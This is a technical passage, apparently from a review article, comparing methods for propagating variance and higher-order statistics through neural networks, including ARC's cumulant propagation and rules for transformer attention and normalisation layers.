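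Moment matching can also fail, because it treats each layer's output as Gaussian even when it isn't. In the ReLU example, the matched Gaussian puts 28% of its probability below zero, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Kuang and Lin construct a case where this makes the output variance badly wrong. A hidden unit outputs either 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit outputs α if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The true output is therefore always zero. Moment matching replaces the hidden unit's output with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%. For α = 100, it gives an output variance of about 222 instead of zero.

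### The case for linearisation

The delta method works for any differentiable activation function, and its formula needs only the function and its slope. Moment matching needs a new derivation for each function, which is why Li and colleagues regard it as less convenient in practice. That objection has weakened. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* gives a general series for the variance,

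Var(f(X)) = Σₖ (σ²ᵏ/k!) (∂ᵏM/∂μᵏ)²,

in which M is the output mean as a function of μ and k runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first term resembles the delta method, but it uses the slope averaged over the whole Gaussian instead of the slope at a single point. For the ReLU in the example, the averaged slope is 0.412 and the first term is 0.034. Adding the second brings the total to 0.050, close to the full 0.052.

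Even without a formula for M, a computer can evaluate the mean and variance of a single unit numerically or look them up in a table, because they are one-dimensional integrals. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), these integrals can be computed exactly for activation functions made of polynomial pieces, such as the ReLU. Speed is also a weak reason to choose linearisation over moment matching. In *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024), Petersen, Mishra and colleagues timed both methods on an image network, ResNet-18, with variances only. A pass through the training data took 28.5 seconds with linearisation and 30.7 with moment matching, compared with 9.9 for the ordinary network.

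Their stronger argument is that linearisation works for some distributions that moment matching cannot handle. A stable distribution keeps its form when independent copies are added or rescaled. The Gaussian and Cauchy distributions are both stable, but the Cauchy has such heavy tails that it has no finite mean or variance for moment matching to use. Linearisation can still handle Cauchy noise by passing on a location and a width instead of a mean and a standard deviation.

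Petersen and colleagues also prove that, for a single ReLU with a Gaussian input, linearisation gives the best Gaussian approximation in total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the example, the true output is exactly zero in 59% of cases. A distribution concentrated entirely at zero gives no probability to the other 41%, so its distance from the true distribution is 0.41. Any Gaussian with positive variance gives an output of exactly zero no probability, so its distance is at least 0.59.

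The theorem is correct, but total variation ignores how far apart values are. It treats an output that is sometimes 0.01 and one that is equally often 100 as the same distance from an output that is always zero, although their variances are very different. An approximation can therefore be optimal in total variation and still get the variance badly wrong.

Petersen and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For a single ReLU, linearisation came closer to the true distribution than moment matching did, except when the mean was very near zero. The example unit is one of these exceptions, with a distance of 0.13 for linearisation and 0.11 for moment matching. The case for linearisation is therefore good when the goal is to approximate the whole distribution, but much weaker when the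 goal is to estimate the variance of a unit near its switching point.

Linearisation also keeps every mean the same as in the ordinary network. Petersen and colleagues count this as an advantage for trained networks, because moment matching shifts the means and can spoil the predictions. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced linearisation with moment matching in their own method. They used small fully connected networks with a diagonal Laplace posterior on four simple image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FMNIST) and two sets of organ scans.

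| Dataset | Accuracy, linearisation | Accuracy, moment matching | Calibration error, linearisation | Calibration error, moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6% | 94.9% | 0.027 | 0.498 |
| FMNIST | 87.8% | 87.6% | 0.011 | 0.104 |
| OrganCMNIST | 85.8% | 72.6% | 0.099 | 0.190 |
| OrganSMNIST | 71.2% | 60.4% | 0.076 | 0.131 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With moment matching, the MNIST network was right 95% of the time, so its calibration error of 0.498 means its average confidence was only about 45%. Such extreme underconfidence suggests the propagated variances were far too large. However, in another experiment in the same paper, linearisation with a KFAC posterior reached only 75% on OrganCMNIST, so the choice of posterior or some other part of the set-up can matter almost as much as the activation rule.

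These results seem to contradict those of Kuang and Lin, perhaps because only one of the two comparisons keeps the covariances between units. Petersen and colleagues tested methods with and without them on a network with four ReLU layers, trained to classify iris flowers from a few measurements. They scored each method by how much its output distribution overlapped with one from a million samples, where 1 is a perfect match. Dropping the covariances changed the scores far more than switching activation rules did. At a noise level of 0.1, linearisation scored 0.979 with covariances and 0.236 without, while an approximate form of moment matching scored 0.972 with them and 0.261 without.

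Their tests on ResNet-18 suggest why ignoring covariances can harm moment matching more. With only variances propagated and very little input noise (a standard deviation of 0.01), the error in the class probabilities was 0.003 for linearisation and 0.021 for moment matching. With ten times as much noise, the errors were 0.049 and 0.044. A plausible explanation is that moment matching uses each variance to adjust the mean, so a variance that is wrong because of missing covariances also makes the prediction wrong. Linearisation computes its means without using the variances, and those means stay accurate as long as the noise is small.

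The shift in the means can also help. Wieczorek and colleagues use moment matching without covariances, but they correct the variances with factors fitted on held-out data. When they replaced only the exact activation moments with the delta method, average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 78.8% to 78.6%, and calibration error rose from 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. The share of inputs the models could answer with an error rate of at most 0.5% fell from 19.1% to 17.4%. At a limit of 1%, it fell from 28.7% to 28.2%, which is within the range of chance. These models were much larger than those of Li and colleagues, so moment matching is workable in modern networks, at least when the variances it depends on are corrected.

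## Correlations between units and errors that grow with depth

The covariances that mattered so much in the tests by Petersen and colleagues arise because units in the same layer share their inputs.

### How shared inputs create correlation

The example unit in the previous section has weights with means 1 and −0.5, and its inputs have variances 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose a second unit in the same layer has weights with means 1 and 0.5 and the same weight variances. Even if the two inputs are independent, each one contributes its variance times the product of its two weights:

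Cov(z₁, z₂) = 1 × 1 × 0.1 + (−0.5) × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05.

Both pre-activations have variance 0.203, so their correlation is about 0.25. The variance of the weights adds nothing to the covariance, because a diagonal posterior treats the two units' weights as independent. So if the inputs are exact, the units in the first layer are independent. Correlation starts in the second layer, where every unit uses the same uncertain outputs from the first.

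Small correlations can matter a great deal in a wide layer. If n units have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

(v/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The diagonal approximation keeps only v/n. With 1,000 units and a correlation of 0.01, the true variance is eleven times as large. The error is usually smaller when the correlations have random signs, because they partly cancel.

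### Errors in both directions

Kuang and Lin consider a layer whose units are perfectly correlated because they all copy one input X, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The output is the average of the copies, so it equals X and has variance 1. The diagonal approximation treats the copies as independent, so it gives a variance of 0.01 for 100 copies, and this value approaches 0 as more copies are added.

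Ignoring correlations can also make the estimated variance too large. If the output is the difference between two copies of a variable with variance 1, it is always zero and so has variance 0, but the diagonal approximation adds the copies' variances and gives 2. In general, if the output is a sum of n copies with weights w₁ to wₙ, its true variance is (w₁ + … + wₙ)², while the diagonal approximation gives w₁² + … + wₙ².

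A pair of ReLU units with opposite weights is less artificial than exact copies and causes similar errors. One outputs X when X is positive, and the other outputs −X when X is negative. Each has variance 0.34. Subtracting the second from the first recovers X, and adding them gives the absolute value of X.

| Output | True variance | Diagonal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 copies of X | 1 | 0.01 |
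| Difference between two copies of X | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU(X) − ReLU(−X), which equals X | 1 | 0.68 |
| ReLU(X) + ReLU(−X), the absolute value of X | 0.36 | 0.68 |

The last two rows have the same hidden units with the same variances. Only a sign in the next layer determines whether the approximation is too low or too high, so no single correction factor for the hidden layer could fix both outputs.

Kuang and Lin found variances that were too small in many of their test networks, including a trained one with five hidden layers of 400 sine units. Redundancy is a likely cause in practice. If many units respond to the same feature or jointly encode one concept, uncertainty about it shifts them together. The diagonal approximation treats their errors as independent, so it averages that uncertainty away.

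### Propagating the full covariance matrix

The remedy is to carry the whole covariance matrix Σ. For a linear layer with fixed weights W, the rule is

Σ_z = W Σ_x Wᵀ,

or, for units i and k,

Cov(zᵢ, zₖ) = Σⱼ Σₗ Wᵢⱼ Wₖₗ Cov(xⱼ, xₗ).

With a diagonal weight posterior, the weight means replace W. Each unit's own variance also increases by Σⱼ sᵢⱼ(vⱼ + μⱼ²) plus the variance of its bias, where sᵢⱼ is the variance of the weight from input j to unit i, and μⱼ and vⱼ are the mean and variance of input j. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* includes Wu and colleagues' more general version for posteriors with correlated weights. The weights must still be independent of the layer's inputs.

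The number of multiplications grows with the cube of the width, compared with the square for an ordinary pass. In a layer of 1,000 units, an ordinary pass takes about a million multiplications, while the two matrix products take about two billion, as many as running 2,000 samples through the layer. Memory use also increases, particularly in transformers.

This removes much of the speed advantage over sampling. On a network with five hidden layers of 400 units, Kuang and Lin's method took 88 milliseconds, while sampling took 1.79 seconds for 65,536 samples. If sampling time is proportional to the number of samples, 88 milliseconds is enough for about 3,200 ordinary random samples, which estimate a Gaussian variance to within about 2.5%. Full covariance propagation is therefore useful when a user needs more precision than that, or an answer without random noise, provided its own approximations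 are accurate enough.

### Covariances after an activation function

The activation function changes the covariances as well as the variances. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* gives a series for the new covariance when the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian:

Cov(f(X₁), f(X₂)) = Σₖ (cᵏ/k!) (∂ᵏM₁/∂μ₁ᵏ)(∂ᵏM₂/∂μ₂ᵏ).

Here c is the covariance of X₁ and X₂, M₁ and M₂ are the output means as functions of the input means, and k runs over the positive integers. The variance series in the previous section is the special case in which both units are the same.

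The first term multiplies the covariance by both units' average slopes. If both example units have a mean of −0.1 before the ReLU, each has an average slope of 0.412, so the first term is 0.05 × 0.412² ≈ 0.0085. The second term adds 0.0009 and the rest are negligible, so the covariance after the ReLU is 0.0094. The correlation falls from 0.25 before the ReLU to 0.18 after it. The delta method would give a covariance of zero, because the ReLU's slope is zero at both means.

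A few terms are usually enough. For two ReLU units with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the largest error in the covariance over a wide range of means was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. The earlier approximation by Wu and colleagues had a largest error of 0.116. For comparison, the true covariance approaches 0.5 when both means are far above zero.

The full procedure also matched sampling closely on small networks. *An Analytic Solution* compares the propagated output variances with variances estimated from 75,000 noisy inputs, in randomly initialised ReLU networks with four and eight layers. The sampled variances were on average 0.7% to 1.6% larger than the propagated ones. For a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, with noise added to individual images, the average difference was between 0.1% and 0.9% for each of the ten class scores. So covariance propagation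 can be accurate in a trained network, at least a small one with noise around a single input.

Kuang and Lin replaced the series with exact formulas for several activation functions, including the ReLU and the GELU. Their formulas also cover residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output. The input and the activation are correlated, and for Gaussian X₁ and X₂ this covariance has a simple form:

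Cov(f(X₁), X₂) = Cov(X₁, X₂) E[f′(X₁)].

If the example ReLU unit's pre-activation is added back to its output, the sum has a variance of 0.42. Ignoring the covariance between the two would give 0.26.

The tests on random networks also used versions of the unscented transform as baselines. This method estimates the output distribution by running the network on a small set of chosen inputs. With large input variance, the median mismatch was about 33 times that of exact moment matching for one version and about 2,000 times for another. These ratios do not measure the benefit of including covariances, because the unscented transform also takes them into account.

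Kuang and Lin also tested networks with uncertain weights on eleven small regression datasets. They trained these networks with sampling, because a network trained with an inaccurate propagation formula can learn weights that compensate for the error. They then compared the exact formulas and the truncated series with a million samples. Exact moment matching came closest, with a KL divergence about ten times lower by their estimate. However, the networks had one hidden layer, exact inputs and independent weights, so there were no covariances between hidden units, and the gain must have come from more accurate variances for single units. The clearest evidence for keeping covariances is still Petersen and colleagues' comparison on the small iris network.

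### What means and covariances leave out

Even a perfect covariance matrix may not be enough for accurate uncertainty estimates. In the previous section's two-step example, a hidden unit outputs 0 or 2, and the next unit responds only to inputs above 3. The second unit's output is always zero, but Gaussian moment matching gives it a nonzero variance.

The error comes from the Gaussian assumption. Each layer has only one unit, so no covariance is missing, and the hidden unit's mean and variance, both 1, are exactly right. Replacing the Gaussian with another fixed shape would not solve the problem in general. Among distributions with mean 1 and variance 1, the probability of exceeding 3 can be anything from zero to just under 20%, so no rule that uses only the mean and variance can give the correct probability for all of them.

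Keeping more information helps, but there is a limit to what any efficient method can achieve. Besides the NP-hardness of the exact output distribution, Kuang and Lin describe computing its exact moments as #P-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for counting problems. A standard construction shows why, using step units that output 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. One such unit turns a Gaussian input into a coin flip, and more of them can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a network can check whether a set of coin flips satisfies any given logical formula. The network's average output is then the share of combinations that satisfy the formula. With 50 coins there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and even deciding whether that share is above zero is NP-complete.

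So unless P = NP, no fast method can be exact for every network, though one could still give good approximations or be exact on networks with helpful structure. Sampling 10,000 inputs usually estimates the share to within about 0.01, whatever the formula, but sampling cannot distinguish a share of zero from a share of one in 10¹⁵.

### Tracking higher moments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has developed a method called cumulant propagation that keeps more than means and covariances. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes the method. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers.) Cumulants are statistics that extend the mean and covariance to larger groups of units. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants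 are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the activations are from Gaussian. The unit that outputs 0 or 2 has a third-order cumulant of zero, because its distribution is symmetric, but a fourth-order cumulant of −2.

The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. Every layer has n units, the weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The algorithm receives the weights of a particular network and never runs it on an input. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, up to a chosen order K, and updates them at each layer. For K = 2 this is a version of covariance propagation.

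The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 units has about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones. A compressed representation reduces storage by a factor of n for third order and above, without changing the result.

The accuracy comes from the width. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n, so the later terms in the series above are tiny. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* therefore predicts that the exact covariance formulas of Kuang and Lin would make little difference in this setting. A unit's variance, however, does not shrink as the network widens, so the algorithm computes variances separately and exactly. Without this adjustment and a related one, its error did not fall as the width grew.

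To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation needs time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers networks with fixed depth, sufficiently large width and polynomial activation functions, when ε² is about 1/n² or smaller but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n.

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, cumulant propagation was also more accurate than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the operations. ARC's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, notes that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in practice because ARC has not seriously optimised them for hardware.

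The advantage was greater for rare events. In one test, the final unit was on only if its input exceeded 3, as in the two-step example. Sampling 5,695 inputs gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in 5,695. With a similar number of operations, third-order cumulant propagation estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that with a relative error below 30%. The final unit's input was a sum over 256 units in a random network, so it was much closer to Gaussian than the two-step example's input of 0 or 2.

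### How the errors accumulate

The advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. The best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling at fourth order. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* conjectures that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. By this formula, doubling the depth could multiply the error by four at second order and by eight at third order. The relative error of sampling does not grow with depth.

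ARC launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), a working draft by one entrant, reports a run of ARC's algorithm at that depth. The third-order version had a mean squared error of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ at depth 4. This roughly 300-fold increase is within the factor of 512 that the conjecture allows. The fourth-order version required too much computation to run.

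The draft attributes the growth to how random ReLU networks pass on errors in the mean. A small error in one layer's means reaches the next layer at about the same size, so errors accumulate with depth. If each of 32 layers contributed an equal error, the total would be about six times a single layer's error if the signs were random, and 32 times if the signs were all the same.

This makes it hard to fix the problem by improving one layer at a time. When the entrant's three-moment method, tested at depth 8, used a more detailed description of each unit's distribution, the activation step became about 50 times more accurate, but the output error changed by less than 1% because most of it came from means that had already drifted in earlier layers. The submitted entry instead combined the propagated estimates with a small number of samples, and scored about twice as well as sampling in the contest.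 This is one entrant's account of their own experiments, but the explanation fits the depth scaling that ARC measured.

The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Their ratio of depth to width is one eighth of that in the first phase, which should favour cumulant propagation.

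### An average over inputs is not an error bar

Cumulant propagation gives the network's average output over a whole distribution of inputs, which does not show how reliable a single prediction is. For a medical classifier, it would give the average tumour score over all scans, but not show which scans the classifier is likely to get wrong. The variances of the hidden units have the same limitation, because they measure how much each unit changes from input to input, not how doubtful its value is for a particular input.

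An error bar for one scan has to start from a different distribution, such as a narrow one around that scan or a posterior over the weights. The rules for propagating cumulants could be adapted to either, but ARC's accuracy guarantees assume standard Gaussian inputs and known, randomly drawn weights.

ARC wants averages because it hopes to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example where a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ inputs to observe the catastrophe. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately with about a million inputs and multiply the results. ARC conjectures that every network has a short explanation of its structure that would let an algorithm match the accuracy of sampling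 with the same compute, by analyzing the weights. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

### What trained networks would require

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the relevant information, but training can change this. Suppose units A and B are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has produced a third unit C equal to their product. Every pair of these units is independent, so the covariance matrix is the same as for three fully independent units. Yet all three are +1 a quarter of the time instead of an eighth, a difference that only a third-order cumulant captures.

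The same construction works for larger groups. If one unit is the product of nine others, any nine of the ten are independent, and only a tenth-order cumulant shows the connection. A layer of 256 units has about 10²⁴ cumulants of that order, so an algorithm would have to identify in advance which ones to track.

ARC suggests supplying that knowledge as "advice" that changes with each training step. The advice would identify the important higher-order cumulants, and it might also describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. It expects ordinary cumulant propagation to fail in these networks because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones.

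*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes an early attempt at training with propagated estimates of the loss, in which a network of width 8 learned to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are only reliable for random weights.

This research is far from handling frontier models. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling by reasoning from the weights of most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters.

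## Carrying variance through a transformer

Transformers contain three operations that the rules so far don't cover: residual connections, normalisation and attention. Li and colleagues, Wieczorek and colleagues, and Bergna and colleagues each worked out rules for them. All three use the diagonal approximation, so missing covariances again cause errors, though in new forms.

### The parts of a block

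A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. Each token has an activation vector, with 768 units in the image model ViT-Base. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with two branches. The attention branch brings information from other tokens into each token's vector. The MLP branch, a small fully connected network, processes each token separately.

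Each branch adds its output to the vector it started from through a residual connection, and the running total is called the residual stream. A normalisation layer rescales the vector, usually before each branch. After the last block, a linear layer computes a score for each class or each possible next word, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The linear and activation rules from the previous sections already cover the MLP branch. The other parts need new approximations.

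### Residual connections

If x is the stream and h(x) is the output of a branch, the new stream is x + h(x). Li and colleagues and Wieczorek and colleagues simply add the two variances:

Var(x + h(x)) ≈ Var(x) + Var(h(x)).

This assumes that x and h(x) are independent, although the branch computes h(x) from x. The missing term is 2 Cov(x, h(x)).

Suppose a single unit x in the residual stream has variance 1. If the branch outputs 0.5x, the new stream is 1.5x and has variance 2.25. If the branch outputs −0.5x, the new stream is 0.5x and has variance 0.25. Adding the variances of the stream and the branch gives 1.25 in both cases.

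Small errors of this kind can build up, because a transformer with 12 blocks has 24 residual additions. The true variance would grow about 97-fold if every branch output 0.1x and shrink to 0.6% of its starting value if every branch output −0.1x, but the rule gives growth of 27% in both cases. These cases are extreme, because real branches don't all change the variance in the same direction.

In a wide layer, each unit of h(x) depends on hundreds of units of x and may depend only weakly on the matching unit. This weak dependence makes the missing term smaller, but only if the units of the stream are uncorrelated. Otherwise, the other units contribute to the term too.

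*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) analyses a setting where adding the variances is correct. Before training, the weights are random with mean zero, so a branch is as likely to reinforce x as to oppose it, and their covariance averages to zero. Each block adds a roughly constant amount of variance, so the total grows in proportion to depth. But this is the variance across randomly initialised networks, not uncertainty about a trained one. After training, the weights have nonzero means. If the branch is wx and w has mean m, its covariance with x is m Var(x).

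Kuang and Lin's exact formula from the previous section gives the missing term when the branch is a single layer. A transformer branch is longer, with a normalisation layer followed by either attention or two linear layers with an activation function between them. Li and colleagues call the independence assumption "potentially harmful" and suggest relaxing it in future work.

### Normalisation layers

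Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, puts each token's vector on a standard scale. For a vector of D units, it computes

yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − m)/√(s² + ε) + βᵢ.

Here m is the average of the D units and s² is their average squared distance from m. The values γᵢ and βᵢ are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. s² measures how much the units of one vector differ from each other, not how uncertain they are.

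The numerator is a weighted sum, so the linear rule covers it. The denominator is the difficulty, because it depends on x. Li and colleagues treat LayerNorm as a linear transformation. As Wieczorek and colleagues describe it, this means computing s² from the propagated means alone and then holding it fixed. Wieczorek and colleagues instead use its expected value,

E[s²] = s²(μ) + (1 − 1/D)v̄,

where s²(μ) is the value computed from the means and v̄ is the average variance of the units. The second term is there because uncertain units are, on average, further apart than their means.

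As an example, suppose four units have means 3, 1, −1 and −3 and variance 4 each, with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε ignored. Computed from the means alone, s² is 5, but its expected value is 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8.

| | Frozen denominator | Expected denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | √5 ≈ 2.24 | √8 ≈ 2.83 |
| Output means | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.06, 0.35, −0.35, −1.06 |
| Variance of each output | 0.60 | 0.375 |
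| Average squared output | 1.6 | 1 |

The last row shows that the expected denominator is the better rule. With these values of γ and β, LayerNorm's outputs have an average square of 1 for any input, so the average squared mean and the average variance must add up to 1. The frozen rule's means already have an average square of 1, so any variance pushes the total above 1, which is impossible. The expected denominator splits the total of 1 between the squared means and the variances.

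The frozen rule therefore overestimates the size of the outputs. Wieczorek and colleagues seem to contradict this when they write that linearisation underestimates the variance in their simulation. But with the inputs they describe, the frozen rule gives output variances about 3.5 times as large as theirs, so they may mean the s² in the denominator, which the rule does underestimate.

The expected denominator is still an approximation, because the true denominator varies with the input. With hundreds of independent units, s² would vary little, but the approximation can fail completely when the units' errors are correlated. If the uncertainty in the example came from one unknown offset shared by all four units, LayerNorm would remove the offset when it subtracts the average, and the true output variance would be zero. Both rules would still give the results in the table, because they use only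 the four variances of 4.

The choice of denominator also affects the means. They stay the same as in the mean network if the denominator is frozen, but using the expected denominator shrinks them as the uncertainty grows, by about 21% in the example.

Bergna and colleagues mix the two approaches. Their language model uses RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the units without subtracting their average. They use the expected denominator for the variances but the frozen one for the means, so that the network's predictions stay the same. For the four units above, the expected squared denominator is 5 + 4 = 9, so each output has variance 4/9 ≈ 0.44. The squared frozen means average 1, so the average squared output is 1.44, although RMSNorm fixes it at 1.

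### Query-key scores

In attention, three linear layers compute a query, a key and a value for each token. To update token t, the model compares its query with the key of every token s and obtains a score

e_ts = q_t · k_s/√d_k,

where d_k is the number of entries in a key. A softmax turns the scores for token t into attention weights a_ts, which are positive and add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values,

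y_t = Σₛ a_ts v_s.

A transformer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called heads, and combines the results with another linear layer.

The linear rule gives the variances of the queries and keys but not of the scores. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both depend on the uncertain activations, so the scores are quadratic in those activations. When a token attends to itself, its query and key come from the same activation vector.

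Suppose this vector is a single number x with mean 1 and variance 0.5, and the query and key both equal x. The score is x², which has mean 1.5 and variance 2.5 if x is Gaussian. Treating the query and key as independent would give a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.25. Scores for different tokens are also correlated, because they all use the same query.

### Fixed attention weights

The softmax adds another difficulty because a Gaussian can describe its outputs badly. With two tokens, each attention weight is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. If that difference is very uncertain, the weight is usually close to 0 or 1.

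For this reason, Li and colleagues ignore the variances of the queries and keys. They compute the attention weights from the means and treat them as exact. Only the values carry variance:

Var(y_t) = Σₛ a_ts² Var(v_s).

Wieczorek and colleagues keep this rule. Bergna and colleagues describe two variants, and this rule is their Variant A, which they use in their experiments.

If a token attends to three others with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each value has variance 1, the output has variance 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Spreading attention evenly over more tokens reduces the variance further. ViT-Base divides an image into 196 patches, and attending equally to all of them leaves 1/196 of the variance, or about 0.5%.

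That reduction is real only if the values have independent errors. With a weight posterior, every token goes through the same uncertain value weights. In a photo of clear sky, the patches are nearly identical, so an error in those weights shifts all their values together. As with the average of identical copies in the previous section, the rule then underestimates the variance, here by a factor of up to 196. The problem remains when the weights are fixed, as in GAPA, where nearly identical activation vectors should have nearly identical errors because they are neighbouring inputs to the same uncertain function.

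Li and colleagues also treat the outputs of different heads as independent.

### Doubt about where the model attends

Treating attention weights as fixed leaves out any uncertainty about which token matters. Take the sentence "The nurse called the doctor because she was late", and suppose one attention head links "she" to the person it refers to. The scores for "nurse" and "doctor" have the same mean, and each has an independent error with variance 2. In one unit, the value is exactly 3 for "nurse" and −3 for "doctor".

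With fixed attention, each token gets a weight of 0.5, so the output and its variance are both 0. In Monte Carlo samples, the weights often strongly favor one of the two tokens. Across these samples, each weight has a variance of about 0.10, and the output has a variance of about 3.5. Propagating variance with fixed attention therefore misses a case where the model's computation may be mixing up the two people.

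Variant B of Bergna and colleagues tries to include this uncertainty. It first computes the variance of each score by treating queries and keys as independent:

Var(e_ts) = (1/d_k) Σₕ [q_th² Var(k_sh) + k_sh² Var(q_th) + Var(q_th) Var(k_sh)],

where h runs over the entries of the query and the key. It then applies the delta method to the softmax:

Var(a_ts) = a_ts² [(1 − a_ts)² Var(e_ts) + Σ_{r≠s} a_tr² Var(e_tr)].

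Finally, it combines the variances of the weights and values:

Var(y_t) = Σₛ [Var(a_ts) v_s² + a_ts² Var(v_s) + Var(a_ts) Var(v_s)].

In the example, the delta method gives each weight a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1. The output then has variance 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5, which is fairly close to the true 3.5. But suppose another unit stands for "works in a hospital" and has the value 3 for both tokens. The weights add up to one, so the output is 3 however the model divides its attention.

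| Values for "nurse" and "doctor" | True variance | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 3.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

Variant B cannot distinguish the two cases because it treats the attention weights as independent. In fact, when one weight rises, others must fall.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) shows more generally what is missed by treating attention as fixed. It compares the outputs of a single attention layer for two random inputs with correlation ρ. If each token attends to itself, noise does not change the attention pattern, and the outputs also have correlation ρ. If the query-key weights are random, each token attends almost entirely to one randomly chosen token, and noise can change which one. The output correlation is then ρ multiplied by the probability that the choice stays the same.

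If ρ = 0.9 and attention's choice stays the same half the time, the outputs would have a correlation of 0.45. Treating attention as fixed assumes the choice always stays the same, which gives a correlation of 0.9. The theory shows that this error depends on how easily the attention pattern changes, and it may be negligible for heads with a stable pattern. The theory does not show how often real patterns change, because it leaves out residual connections and normalisation, and trained attention is not random.

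In Wieczorek and colleagues' method, uncertainty affects attention indirectly, because the expected denominator shrinks the means that enter the attention layer. A score multiplies two of these means, so in the LayerNorm example it would fall to 5/8 of its frozen value (ignoring biases). The attention weights therefore become more even when the stream is uncertain. But the weights have no variance, so a head that reliably attends evenly would look the same as one whose attention pattern is uncertain.

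### How uncertain scores compound with depth

Bergna and colleagues found that variances can grow quickly with the number of layers under Variant B. Doubling the input variances of a linear layer with fixed weights doubles its output variance. In Variant B, doubling the variances of the queries, keys and values can multiply the last term of the output variance by eight. The product Var(q)Var(k) contributes a factor of four, and Var(v) contributes another factor of two. The delta method also puts no upper limit on the variance of an attention weight, the same fault it has with a sigmoid.

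Variant A is also much faster. Bergna and colleagues could not directly use FlashAttention, a standard program for computing attention efficiently, but they expect that a modified version could compute the squared weights without added overhead. They chose Variant A for these reasons, assuming that the model attends to the right tokens and that only the tokens' content is uncertain.

That assumption is convenient, but the problems with Variant B don't make it more plausible. A language model can easily attend to the wrong name or line of code, and these are among the mistakes a user would most want to detect.

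### The memory cost of covariances

Keeping the covariances would fix several of these errors, but it requires especially large amounts of memory in transformers because they have one vector per token. For L tokens with d units each, an ordinary pass stores Ld activations per layer. Storing the covariances between units of the same token takes Ld² numbers, and storing those between all units of all tokens takes L²d². Wieczorek and colleagues estimate that the increase is a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 for typical sizes.

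The table shows the cost for one layer of ViT-Base, with 196 patches, 768 units and four bytes per number.

| What is stored | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | 150,528 | 0.6 MB |
| Means and variances | 301,056 | 1.2 MB |
| Full covariance within each token | 116 million | 0.46 GB |
| Full covariance across tokens | 22.7 billion | 91 GB |

Covariance matrices are symmetric, so storing each pair once would halve the last two figures. The memory needed also grows quickly with input length. For 10,000 tokens with 3,072 units each, the full covariance across tokens would take about 3.8 million gigabytes.

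Wieczorek and colleagues suggest approximating the covariance matrix, for example by keeping only certain blocks or by describing it with a few shared directions of variation (a low-rank approximation). Bergna and colleagues argue that the variance would still compound if a low-rank approximation used too few directions, and that using enough of them would again require too much computation.

### The output softmax

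The final softmax is easier than the softmaxes inside attention, because it acts on a single vector of class scores and no later layer needs a Gaussian from it. Wieczorek and colleagues draw scores from the propagated Gaussian, apply the softmax to each draw and average the results. This adds almost no time, because the network runs only once.

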